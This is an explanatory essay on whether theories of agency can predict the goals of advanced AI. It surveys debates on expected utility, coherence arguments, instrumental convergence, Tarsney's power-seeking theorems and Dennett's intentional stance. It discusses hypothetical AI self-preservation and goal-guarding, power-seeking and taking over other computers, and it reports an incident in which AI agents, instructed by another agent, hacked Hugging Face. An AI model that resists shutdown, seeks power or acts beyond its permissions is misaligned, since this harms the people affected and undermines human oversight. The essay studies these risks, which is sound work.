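# Whether theories of agency can predict the goals of advanced AI, and what abilities pursuing goals requires

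## What it means to predict an AI system's goals

An AI system's goals are the things the system itself is trying to bring about or do. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI, want to predict these goals because a very capable system might pursue something its makers never intended. Reading the makers' specifications is not enough, because a system's own goals can differ from its design objective. Richard Ngo (2020) draws this distinction in *AGI safety from first principles*, where the design objective is whatever people, or a process such as evolution, built or selected the system to do well at. Insects, for example, sustain complex, hierarchical societies by following instincts that evolution gave them, though no insect aims at a working society. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Ngo thinks the phrase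 also fits image classifiers and, probably, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two programs that learned to play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

Ngo's other example is a stock-trading program whose makers build it to accumulate power. It trades very well without understanding how its trades affect society, so it gains power without aiming at it. Ngo counts this as one of three ways AI systems could end up with power over people. In the other two, a system seeks power as a means to another goal or for its own sake. All three kinds of system could look alike from the outside for a long time, but they would presumably behave differently when circumstances changed. If its existing route to power closed, a system that aims at power would have a reason to look for a new one, while the trading program would not.

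### Reward and goals

Today's AI agents get most of their behaviour from training. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes the system's situation, or its history so far, to its next action. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) calls reinforcement learning the dominant way of training agents. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a number called the reward measures how well it is doing, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make behaviour followed by high reward more likely. Engineers choose the reward to track what they want from the system, so it amounts to the design objective in numerical form.

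Whether a trained system adopts its reward as its own goal is an empirical question. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the reward as the goal by definition: "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent." This convention is harmless for setting up a training problem, but it can be false as a prediction about the trained system. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against expecting very capable trained policies to aim at reward, though a later note limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward without modelling the environment. Levine agrees that trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their goal, especially outside their training conditions. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to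 open chests with keys. In surroundings full of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such results carry over to more capable systems, because many of them come from very simple agents.

The reward a system receives in training does not determine which goal it acquires. In an example Ngo gave in an exchange with readers, a system earns reward every time it solves a mathematics problem, and during training it can only think about the problems. It could acquire the goal of solving them by any means or the goal of solving them by thinking, since both earn the same reward throughout training. Outside training, a system with the first goal might take over other people's computers to get its answers, while a system with the second would keep thinking. Nobody yet has a theory that predicts what motivations a training procedure will produce, which Levine considers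 an important gap.

### Instrumental convergence and its missing premise

An older approach is to predict some of a system's goals without knowing its final goals. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps with another goal. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a few instrumental goals serve a very wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

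Self-preservation is the clearest case. One of Bostrom's examples of a final goal that no human would have is counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. A system with only this goal can go on counting next year if it still exists, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to keep its final goal intact, since it will stop counting sand if that goal changes to something else. Acquiring resources, developing technology and improving oneself are other standard examples.

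Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligent system will want. If designers can reliably give a system a goal, a forecaster can look at which goal they chose. If someone creates a digital mind by copying a human brain, the copy may inherit the human's motives. Without either kind of knowledge, a forecaster can still look at convergent instrumental reasons, which are reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals under a wide range of final goals. Forecasters have had to rely heavily on this third method because a system trained with rewards may not acquire the goal its designers chose, and nobody has copied a human brain.

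Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis needs further argument before it can support predictions about what an AI system will pursue. It infers that intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things from the claim that those things would be useful for most goals. Thorstad calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behaviour Goal Pursuit, and he argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

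Ngo gives a different reason why people might not pursue something useful for their goals. Someone who wants a coffee could slightly raise the chance of getting one by ordering ten, but hardly anyone does. Some people want to save the money, but Ngo thinks that even people who don't mind the expense would usually just want a coffee, rather than to make getting one as probable as possible. They would therefore order only one even without competing values like those that keep Thorstad out of the bank.

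Concluding that a system will pursue something because it is useful therefore requires a premise about what kind of agent the system is. In Ngo's version, the agent must have final goals on a large enough scale to benefit from power, and it must identify the useful instrumental goals and pursue them even when this leads to extreme outcomes. An intelligent system might instead have only small-scale goals, follow rules about how to act whatever the results, or carry out instructions much as a calculator does sums, with no goals of its own. Formal work tends to assume the premise from the start. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) assumes an agent that maximises expected utility.

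Ngo is wary of using human history to supply the missing evidence, although people do accumulate money and influence and use them for other ends. Evolution gave people a direct drive towards power, so it is hard to tell how much human ambition comes from reasoning about what power is good for. Humanity was also able to conquer the planet through many individuals inventing slightly better tools or exploring slightly further afield, without anyone having to strategise across centuries.

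### Behavioural and cognitive definitions

Supplying the premise requires defining what makes something an agent with goals. The definition can be behavioural, referring only to what a system does in response to its inputs, or cognitive, referring to the processes inside the system that produce its behaviour.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) compares the two approaches using the example of a mouse in a maze with cheese in it. On the paper's behavioural measure, taken from MacDermott and colleagues, the mouse aims at the cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements well by assuming it is optimising for cheese. A mouse that turns at random scores lowest, and a mouse that always takes the uniquely best turn scores highest. A cognitive approach would look inside the mouse for whatever steers it.

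Both approaches have problems. Without the cheese, every path through the maze is equally good, so the behavioural measure gives the same score to a mouse that is searching hard and one that is wandering. Even with the cheese in place, the mouse's route does not show whether it wants this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Ngo adds that a system can pursue a goal but choose its actions badly, so a definition based on the best actions may miss that goal. This is his main reason for wanting to look inside the system.

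Looking inside a system for its goal is also difficult, because two systems may pursue the same goal through different internal workings, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by searching for yellow things need not have any internal description of cheese. To support their doubts, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but the experiment is weak support for such a broad claim, because the networks only classified data points and did no planning, and because it is hard to work out from raw weights what a network computes.

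In a 2021 discussion about how to define intelligence, Ngo held that a cognitive definition would be much more useful than a behavioural one for thinking about advanced AI, even if both ranked all possible agents identically. The other participant, Linch, cared mainly about cases where the rankings differ. Ngo has a point about forecasting, because ranking systems by their behaviour doesn't explain why they behave that way, and without an explanation it is hard to know how they would behave in different circumstances.

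### Two tests for an account of goals

An account of agency can help predict what an AI system will do only if it rules out some possible behaviour. For example, an account could treat whatever a robot does as its goal, so that a robot that fetches coffee wants to fetch it and a robot that spills coffee wants to spill it. That account would fit every robot, so it would not help predict what the next one will do.

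The other test is whether the account predicts behaviour in situations nobody has observed. Much of the practical interest in AI systems' goals comes from wanting such predictions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) point out in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that if a system behaves as if it has a certain goal or belief, people can make reasonable predictions about it in new situations, including those where thorough safety evaluation is impractical.

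An account can pass one test and fail the other. "It keeps the room warm" describes a thermostat well in an ordinary house, and it rules out a great deal, such as the heating staying off all through a cold night. But Levine imagines someone wiring the thermostat's output to an air conditioner. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which chills the room further, so the thermostat keeps it running. The description fails here even though it fit every situation anyone had seen before. To keep succeeding after such rewirings, an agent would need some way of tracking what its actions now do.

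"Predicting an AI's goals" can also mean several things, and evidence for one may leave the others open:

- **Whether the system will have goals of its own.** It might only be competent at its design objective, as an insect or a calculator is.
- **Which goals it will have.** Intelligence is a poor guide here if Bostrom is right about what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.
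- **What it will do, given its goals.** Instrumental convergence belongs under this heading. It offers some idea of how a goal-pursuing system will act even when its final goals are unknown, but it presupposes that the system pursues goals.

Ngo was dissatisfied with existing arguments about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human abilities, so he wrote his report to assemble the most compelling case that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. The case has four premises: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, these systems will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they would gain control of humanity's future. The chapter on goals and agency, which Ngo published on the AI Alignment Forum on 29 September 2020, concerns the second premise. In it, he criticises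 three accounts of what it is to have a goal. Expected utility theory represents an agent's preferences as numbers and has the agent choose whatever scores highest on average. Ngo objects that practically any behaviour fits this description. Dennett's intentional stance involves predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting sensibly on them. Ngo thinks this works only for someone who already knows what goals the system is likely to have. Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo considers this a promising start because it defines optimisers by their cognition, but he finds it unclear what, if anything, even a human brain explicitly represents. He proposes asking instead which cognitive abilities a system needs to pursue goals and whether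 training would produce them. He lists six abilities, each a matter of degree, as a starting point rather than a complete definition.

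## Expected utility theory and why it allows any behaviour

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It rests on a theorem proved in the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. If a chooser's preferences satisfy four conditions, then there is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher average number. Some arguments about AI risk start from this result. The reasoning is roughly that a superintelligent system will be rational, so it will satisfy the conditions, so it will maximise a utility function, so it will pursue goals and gather power. Ngo disputes the last step and argues that practically any behaviour fits the theory, drawing on an argument by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher.

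### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem is about preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with only one outcome. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
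- Independence: a chooser who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble that includes some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
- Continuity: if a chooser prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. We can give coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. To find the utility of tea, we look for the gamble between coffee and water that she likes as much as a sure cup of tea. If that gamble has a 60% chance of coffee, tea gets 0.6. A coin toss between coffee and water has a utility of 0.5, so she will choose the tea instead. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, we can use these three numbers to predict her choice between any two gambles on the three drinks. No set of numbers will do this if her preferences violate any of the axioms.

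Mathematicians call this a representation theorem because it compactly represents a large number of choices. In Shah's example, a full description of someone's choices between ten outcomes would have to cover 45 pairs. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes is enough. Including gambles makes the number of possible choices infinite, but ten numbers still describe all of them.

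The numbers summarise preferences the chooser already has. Advising someone to maximise expected utility is therefore strange, because anyone who satisfies the axioms already does so, and anyone who violates them has no such quantity to maximise. The theorem also doesn't restrict which outcomes get high numbers. The woman could just as well have preferred water to coffee, or cared only about the colour of the cup.

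### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 Shah used this freedom to show that every possible system maximises some utility function. For a system with any policy, we can define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if *a* is the action the policy picks after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system then gets 1, the highest possible value, at every step, so it maximises U.

His main example is a robot that only twitches, because its motors are wired to a random number generator. Nothing inside the robot calculates utilities, but it is an expected utility maximiser, because after every history it makes some particular twitch and U assigns 1 to exactly that twitch. A system that always takes the option labelled "A" is also an expected utility maximiser.

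The construction needs a small change for systems that can stop running, as a co-author of an earlier paper containing the same idea pointed out to Shah. Suppose the robot's policy takes it over a ledge at its third step, and it breaks, having earned 3 points. If it had stepped back instead, it would have earned nothing for that step, but it could have followed its policy for another hundred steps and finished with 102 points. Falling off the ledge would then not maximise U. Awarding 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this, because a robot that steps back then finishes with only 2 points. Shah agreed, and explained that he had been thinking of systems that run for ever.

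A robot whose goal is to twitch as much as possible has a reason to protect its motors, because it can't twitch if it breaks. If it were clever enough, it might also acquire resources to keep itself running. The randomly wired robot will do neither. If it breaks, Shah says, we can simply credit it with a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking at that exact moment. Both robots maximise expected utility, so we can't predict whether a robot will resist being switched off just from knowing that it does so.

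The twitching robot is stupid, but Shah argues that an intelligent system, the kind people worry about, could behave in the same way. It might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but choose its actions without using the predictions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from the theorem. The systems people can build can also behave irregularly. A lookup table with an arbitrary action for every possible history would be larger than the physical universe, but a small device can act irregularly without one by using a random number generator to control its motors.

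Shah also argues that the theorem adds little support to arguments about AI risk. Most of its axioms are about probabilities, so in a universe without chance, where an AI system could predict exactly what would follow from each action, almost all that would remain of the theorem is that the system's preferences are transitive. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent system would still be dangerous in that universe must have some reason other than the theorem.

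Shah's critics have mostly accepted the construction and disputed its importance. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Shah has conceded that the theory does rule something out if we also know how a system would choose in situations that never arise. But he thinks the argument for AI risk would still need assumptions about what kinds of things the system prefers.

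### World histories and momentary states

U assigns numbers to histories. Much of the writing that Shah criticised seems to be about a narrower kind of preference, over states of the world at a single moment. The theorem applies to both, because an "outcome" can be anything a chooser might have preferences about.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If we compare only the state of the world before and after, the traveller has spent money to end up where she began, though she may have wanted to spend some time in Paris. Preferences over histories can explain her trip, but they can also explain any other behaviour, including paying to travel in circles for ever.

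Restricting preferences to momentary states rules out much more, and in fact too much, because people care about how things come about. Someone may want to keep a promise or win an election fairly, but a snapshot of the world with her in office leaves out how she got there. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would be limited to snapshots. He also doubts that this limit would stop preferences from depending on history, since a detailed enough snapshot contains traces of the past, such as memories and bank records. To prevent this, the snapshots would have to be very coarse and include only the kinds of features that people care about.

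Even then one loophole remains. A system that is indifferent between all states maximises its utility whatever it does.

Several participants in the debate have looked for something in between, such as a utility function that covers a number of future moments, or one that adds up the time spent in different states, so that a week in Paris has a value of its own. One commenter thinks the usual arguments would still work for such preferences, and would start to fail only for a system that cares more about its immediate actions than about anything they lead to. Such utility functions seem a sensible way to describe most human goals, but they assume something about what agents care about that does not follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

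### The money-pump argument

The usual argument that an advanced AI system would satisfy the axioms is that a system with inconsistent preferences would lose things it values. Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments, and the simplest is the money pump.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise these arguments in AI safety, illustrates it with fruit. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, in each case strongly enough to pay a penny to swap. Starting with an apple, it pays a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again and three cents less. A trader could repeat the cycle a hundred times and take three dollars.

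Making all these trades is a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. Here the agent could have kept the apple and the money. If very capable systems avoid dominated strategies, they will not have circular preferences like these.

The argument assumes that the agent cares only about which fruit it has and how much money is left. An agent with preferences over histories might value the sequence of swaps itself and willingly pay three cents for it. Even without this problem, the theorem requires considerably more than preferences without cycles.

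### Thornley on preferences with gaps

People in AI safety have often written that there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it acts like an expected utility maximiser. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) reviewed the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and two later relatives do not concern dominated strategies. Some of the other results are about degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

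Thornley concentrates on completeness, which requires more than that an agent choose something when it has to. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and completeness allows only one of them, indifference. If someone has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make her prefer it, which shows that she was indifferent. Completeness forbids the other way, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. If she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may well still have none after we add a dollar to the egg.

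Agents with gaps can be money-pumped too. The woman has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album in exchange for both. She has no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar, so she may accept. The trader then offers her just the egg in exchange for the album. Again she has no preference and may accept, leaving her a dollar worse off than when she started.

But nothing in her preferences forces her to make both trades. She can adopt the rule that if she has turned down an option, she will not later choose anything she likes less than it. She has given up the egg and the dollar, so she will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that an agent following this rule is safe from every money pump for completeness, and that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the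 trades on offer. The second result holds because the rule excludes only options worse than one the agent has already turned down. If the agent liked the remaining option even less than an excluded one, everything still available would be worse than what it had turned down, and an agent with foresight would never have turned that down.

An agent like this violates completeness, so it cannot be an expected utility maximiser, because every expected utility maximiser satisfies all four axioms. Its choice between the egg and the album depends on what it had before, so no single ranking of the options will predict it. Without completeness, the case for the other three axioms is also weaker. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

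Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move between any two situations, with a negative price where it would demand payment. Suppose also that no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to move from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to return to the first. If it would return for nothing, the whole trip would cost it money. The theorem therefore derives a form of consistency from the absence of money pumps. Thornley accepted it, but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. It also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair. By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake or had just left an assumption unstated. Thornley maintains that the definition of "coherence theorem" doesn't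 matter, because the claim in the argument is false whatever it is called.

Another reply is that we can redescribe the outcomes so that an agent with gaps looks like an expected utility maximiser from the outside. We can, but Shah's construction does the same for a twitching robot, so the redescription gives us no reason to expect any particular behaviour from the agent. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* makes the more practical complaint that Thornley struggled in discussion to give concrete examples of how such an agent would behave. The rule itself seems easy enough to build, though, since the agent only has to remember the options it has turned down.

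Thornley's result shows that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility. It is less reassuring about how an agent with gaps in its preferences would behave. The woman with the egg still prefers more money to less, and a powerful system with preferences like hers could still go to great lengths to get what it does prefer.

### Grace's case for a force towards goals

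Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, but she disputes that this makes the theory useless for forecasting. Forecasts are about probabilities, and pressure towards coherent preferences might make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without making any kind impossible.

She also thinks Shah's construction wrongly focuses on a system's behaviour instead of its preferences. An observer can always find a utility function that fits what a system does, but the system may have actual preferences inside it, and those may conflict. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, switches to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user is now paying $6 a week for a membership with morning classes he can't attend. The program may have wanted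 exactly that series of transactions. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and to keep his money, and weighs the two differently each time it compares offers, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each to show that inner conflict can be real even when it doesn't affect behaviour. One couple are enjoying a chat. The other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

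Grace describes three ways the pressure towards consistency could operate. A system might notice its inconsistencies and fix them, its makers might fix them, or more consistent systems might outcompete the rest. She expects the resulting system to behave much like the original, but with less waste. A system that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is very unlikely to end up wanting one exact sequence of purchases, or to become a twitching robot. It will probably look more goal-directed in the everyday sense, because a system gets more done when it stops working against itself.

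She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of human existence, as shown by the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate independence. A system without anything like preferences might not be subject to the pressure at all, though its makers could still have reasons to change it.

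In the discussion under Grace's essay, Shah replied that she had misunderstood what he was arguing against. He accepted that a system which already cares about things will tend to pursue them more consistently, but denied that a system must care about anything merely because it is intelligent. He thought it questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cared about things, and he could imagine superintelligent expert systems that did not. Grace then separated two claims. A system *weakly* has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes, and it *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Her argument is about how a system gets from weak goals to strong ones. Shah agreed that it makes sense there, though neither of them knew how large the effect would be. He considered the step from intelligence to weak goals poorly supported.

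Ngo's more basic objection was that Grace's argument relies on preferences inside the system, but she defines a preference as a tendency to produce certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That definition still describes behaviour, so Shah's criticism applies to it too. Grace also claimed that systems would reform themselves into expected utility maximisers. Ngo didn't call this false, but he said he didn't know what it meant and doubted that anyone else did.

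Ngo compared utility to the health points that characters have in computer games. Theorems can be proved about health points, for instance that in a certain class of games it is always good to have more. Real people have something similar, since they die if they suffer enough damage. But doctors who understand health points do not necessarily understand health. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a theory of health points could be very useful if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, and said economists use utilities in much the same way. A doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would still fail, because a theory of health points doesn't explain cells or metabolism.

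Grace's parked cars suggest that expected utility theory can describe something inside a system. But we already understand the wishes of the couple in the car, and we could ask them. In an AI system, researchers would first have to find the parts that play the couple's role, and the theory doesn't explain how to do that.

### The exchange of 2026

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, commenting under Shah's original essay that Shah had missed how the argument works. In practice, he wrote, a strategy that runs in circles will score badly in almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes. Such strategies also do badly under natural selection, which is why animals mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want. An agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove it. As evidence, he cited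 an incident covered by MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too disorganised to do it.

A commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the system, and the second is that a highly competent system of this kind will end up pursuing power and other convergent instrumental goals. Shah's point was only that the first part can't be left out. For example, a system might want to act at random from moment to moment, without any foresight, and it would have no use for power however well it satisfied that desire. The commenter considered Yudkowsky's appeal to training a good way to support the first part, and expects future powerful systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But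 no theorem guarantees that they will, and the commenter thought Yudkowsky's earlier writings tended to assume it without argument.

The reply seems right. Yudkowsky's comment gives a good reason to expect that trained systems won't waste effort going in circles, but that reason is a claim about training, which someone could reject while accepting all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It also covers only preferences that lower a system's score, so training would not select against a preference about how to act that doesn't lower the score. We therefore need evidence about training to know how far it makes outcomes matter to a system.

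A system's behaviour also depends on which outcomes its goal covers. Early writing on instrumental convergence used a chess program as an example of a system that would seek resources to play better. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human, and, as one of Shah's readers remarked, nobody has seen them shut down other programs to free up computing power. They aim at winning, but they consider only moves on the board. Another reader described how a chess program could still gain resources by accident, by causing other programs to shut down without representing them at all. If it learned to search so widely that the computer ran out of memory, the operating system might close other programs to make room, and the chess program would then search deeper and win more often.

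### When an agent with unknown goals would seek power

Expected utility theory does make predictions when combined with premises about outcomes. Tarsney derives them for an agent whose final goals are unknown. He calls his assumption that the agent maximises expected utility substantive, and he doubts that optimisation would eliminate every other kind of agent.

Tarsney's agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Its utility depends only on the outcome, and it knows that its utility function will not change. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random, subject to three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how likely a function is, so no outcome is favoured. Every region of possible utility functions has a positive probability. The probability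 of drawing a function that gives all outcomes the same utility is zero, which rules out an agent that is indifferent to everything.

Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He gives four precise definitions of "wider range" and proves how a random agent would choose between a more powerful position and a less powerful one.

| Comparison | What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
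|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | It is more likely to take the more powerful position |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | It takes the more powerful position with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | It is at least as likely to take the more powerful position |
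| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | It is more likely to take the more powerful position |

Survival is an example of inclusion because, by doing nothing, a surviving agent can usually get much the same result as if it had been destroyed, and it also has other options. Money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority, to the extent that they raise the chance of success at any goal. Under interiority, an agent in the stronger position can take the best lottery available from the weaker one and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Since the agent is not indifferent to everything, it can always improve on the weaker position, and it will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

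These results assume that different paths can lead to the same outcome. If every complete history counted as a separate outcome, no two branches of the tree would share one. One position could then never offer every outcome that another does, and inclusion and interiority would give no rankings.

Taking one path in practice nearly always closes off something that another would have left open, so these two comparisons will seldom apply exactly. Relabelling the outcomes allows more comparisons but weakens the predictions. Tarsney gives a case in which one path leads to a single fixed lottery and the other to a choice between two. The second path offers more by the standard of permuted inclusion. But compared with the fixed lottery, both of its lotteries shift probability from the first outcome to the second, so an agent will take the second path only if it prefers the second outcome, which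 has a probability of one half.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster will choose the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the second, where it can get that outcome with probability a half instead of a third. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, a forecaster can't say which position offers more of the power agents want.

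The predictions are firmest when an agent has a realistic chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing can be better than this for an expected utility maximiser, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Most such agents would be tempted by it, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or would lose too much by trying. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. In such a world, knowing that power is useful may be little help in predicting what an AI system will do.

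Agents can seek power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from others. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney leaves out agents that object to certain actions regardless of their consequences. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse power in any situation, so no prediction about such agents could be certain. He suggests that a truly ignorant forecaster should consider an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion, in which case the weaker predictions might still hold. But he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble a random draw. They might predictably include a dislike of seeking power, or be close enough to human values that an AI system's power would do no harm.

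## Attributing goals in order to predict behaviour

Expected utility theory can predict a system's choices only after someone has supplied its goals. People routinely attribute goals to one another to predict behaviour. If a woman is running towards a bus stop as a bus pulls in, we assume she wants to catch it and expect her to get on. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and he based on it an account of what it is to have beliefs and goals.

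### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) introduced the idea by asking how to predict a chess computer's next move. One way, which Dennett calls the physical stance, is to trace the electrical signals through the machine using the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be impractically long. Another way, the design stance, is to study the program and assume that the machine will run it correctly. We take this stance whenever we trust an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. But the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance, which meant working out the most sensible move for a player trying to win and expecting the computer to make it.

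Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks the strategy into steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. These are mostly truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within reach.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have. For people, the list starts with things like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
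4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

You can predict that a chess program will not take your knight if it would then lose a rook a few moves later, because it "knows" about the rook and does not "want" to lose it. Attributing beliefs and desires also predicts what a thermostat will do. It will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room has reached the right temperature.

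Dennett came to define agency by behaviour, so nothing inside the system has to look like a belief or a desire. In 1971 he said only that we can predict some systems by ascribing beliefs to them, whatever we choose to call these. By 1981 he held that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour.

The definition excludes more systems than expected utility theory does, because attributing goals to a system must help predict its behaviour. Dennett compares the strategy with astrology. If astrology predicted some people's behaviour, we could call those people astrological systems, but as far as anyone knows it doesn't work on anyone. Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function, but we can write that function down only after seeing each twitch, so it doesn't help us predict the next one.

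### Where the goals come from

Ngo mainly objects to the step of working out what a system ought to want. We can do this for a chess program because its makers built it to win, and for other people because we share most of their desires. Ngo doubts that we can do it for a neural network with a trillion parameters. He wants to use a theory of agency to find out whether the network's goals resemble ours and lead to behaviour in similar ways, so assuming that they do would not answer his question.

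In 1971, Dennett imagined travellers finding a planet whose inhabitants are as unlike humans as possible. If natural selection has shaped these creatures, the travellers can identify what threatens and sustains them, work out which goals would help them survive and reproduce, and start predicting how they will behave. The travellers do not need to assume that the creatures have any human tastes or feelings.

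For a neural network, training would take the place of natural selection, and the design objective that of survival. But Dennett claimed only that selection fits creatures to some of the more common events in their environment. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys was also well fitted to its usual surroundings. An observer who assumed it had the goal it ought to have, opening chests, would have mispredicted its behaviour in a place full of keys. Attributing to a system the goal it ought to have is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

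Ngo was writing in 2020, and observers now often have better evidence of what an AI agent is trying to do, because people give it tasks in ordinary language and can sometimes read its reasoning. Levine considers the intentional stance an increasingly useful way to predict such agents. For example, someone whose agent botches a travel booking will naturally wonder what it was trying to do. Hundreds of agents took part in the hack of Hugging Face after another AI agent gave them that goal, and investigators relied on transcripts of their reasoning to understand how they pursued it. Such evidence helps with goals that someone has stated, but an agent might also have learned goals in training that nobody has stated, and Ngo's problem remains for those.

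### Are there few enough goals to guess?

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo in the discussion under *AGI safety from first principles*. He agreed that the stance requires assumptions about a system's goals, but he didn't think this made it very hard to apply to neural networks. He argued that goals have a special structure. For example, they are compressed, so there are not that many of them.

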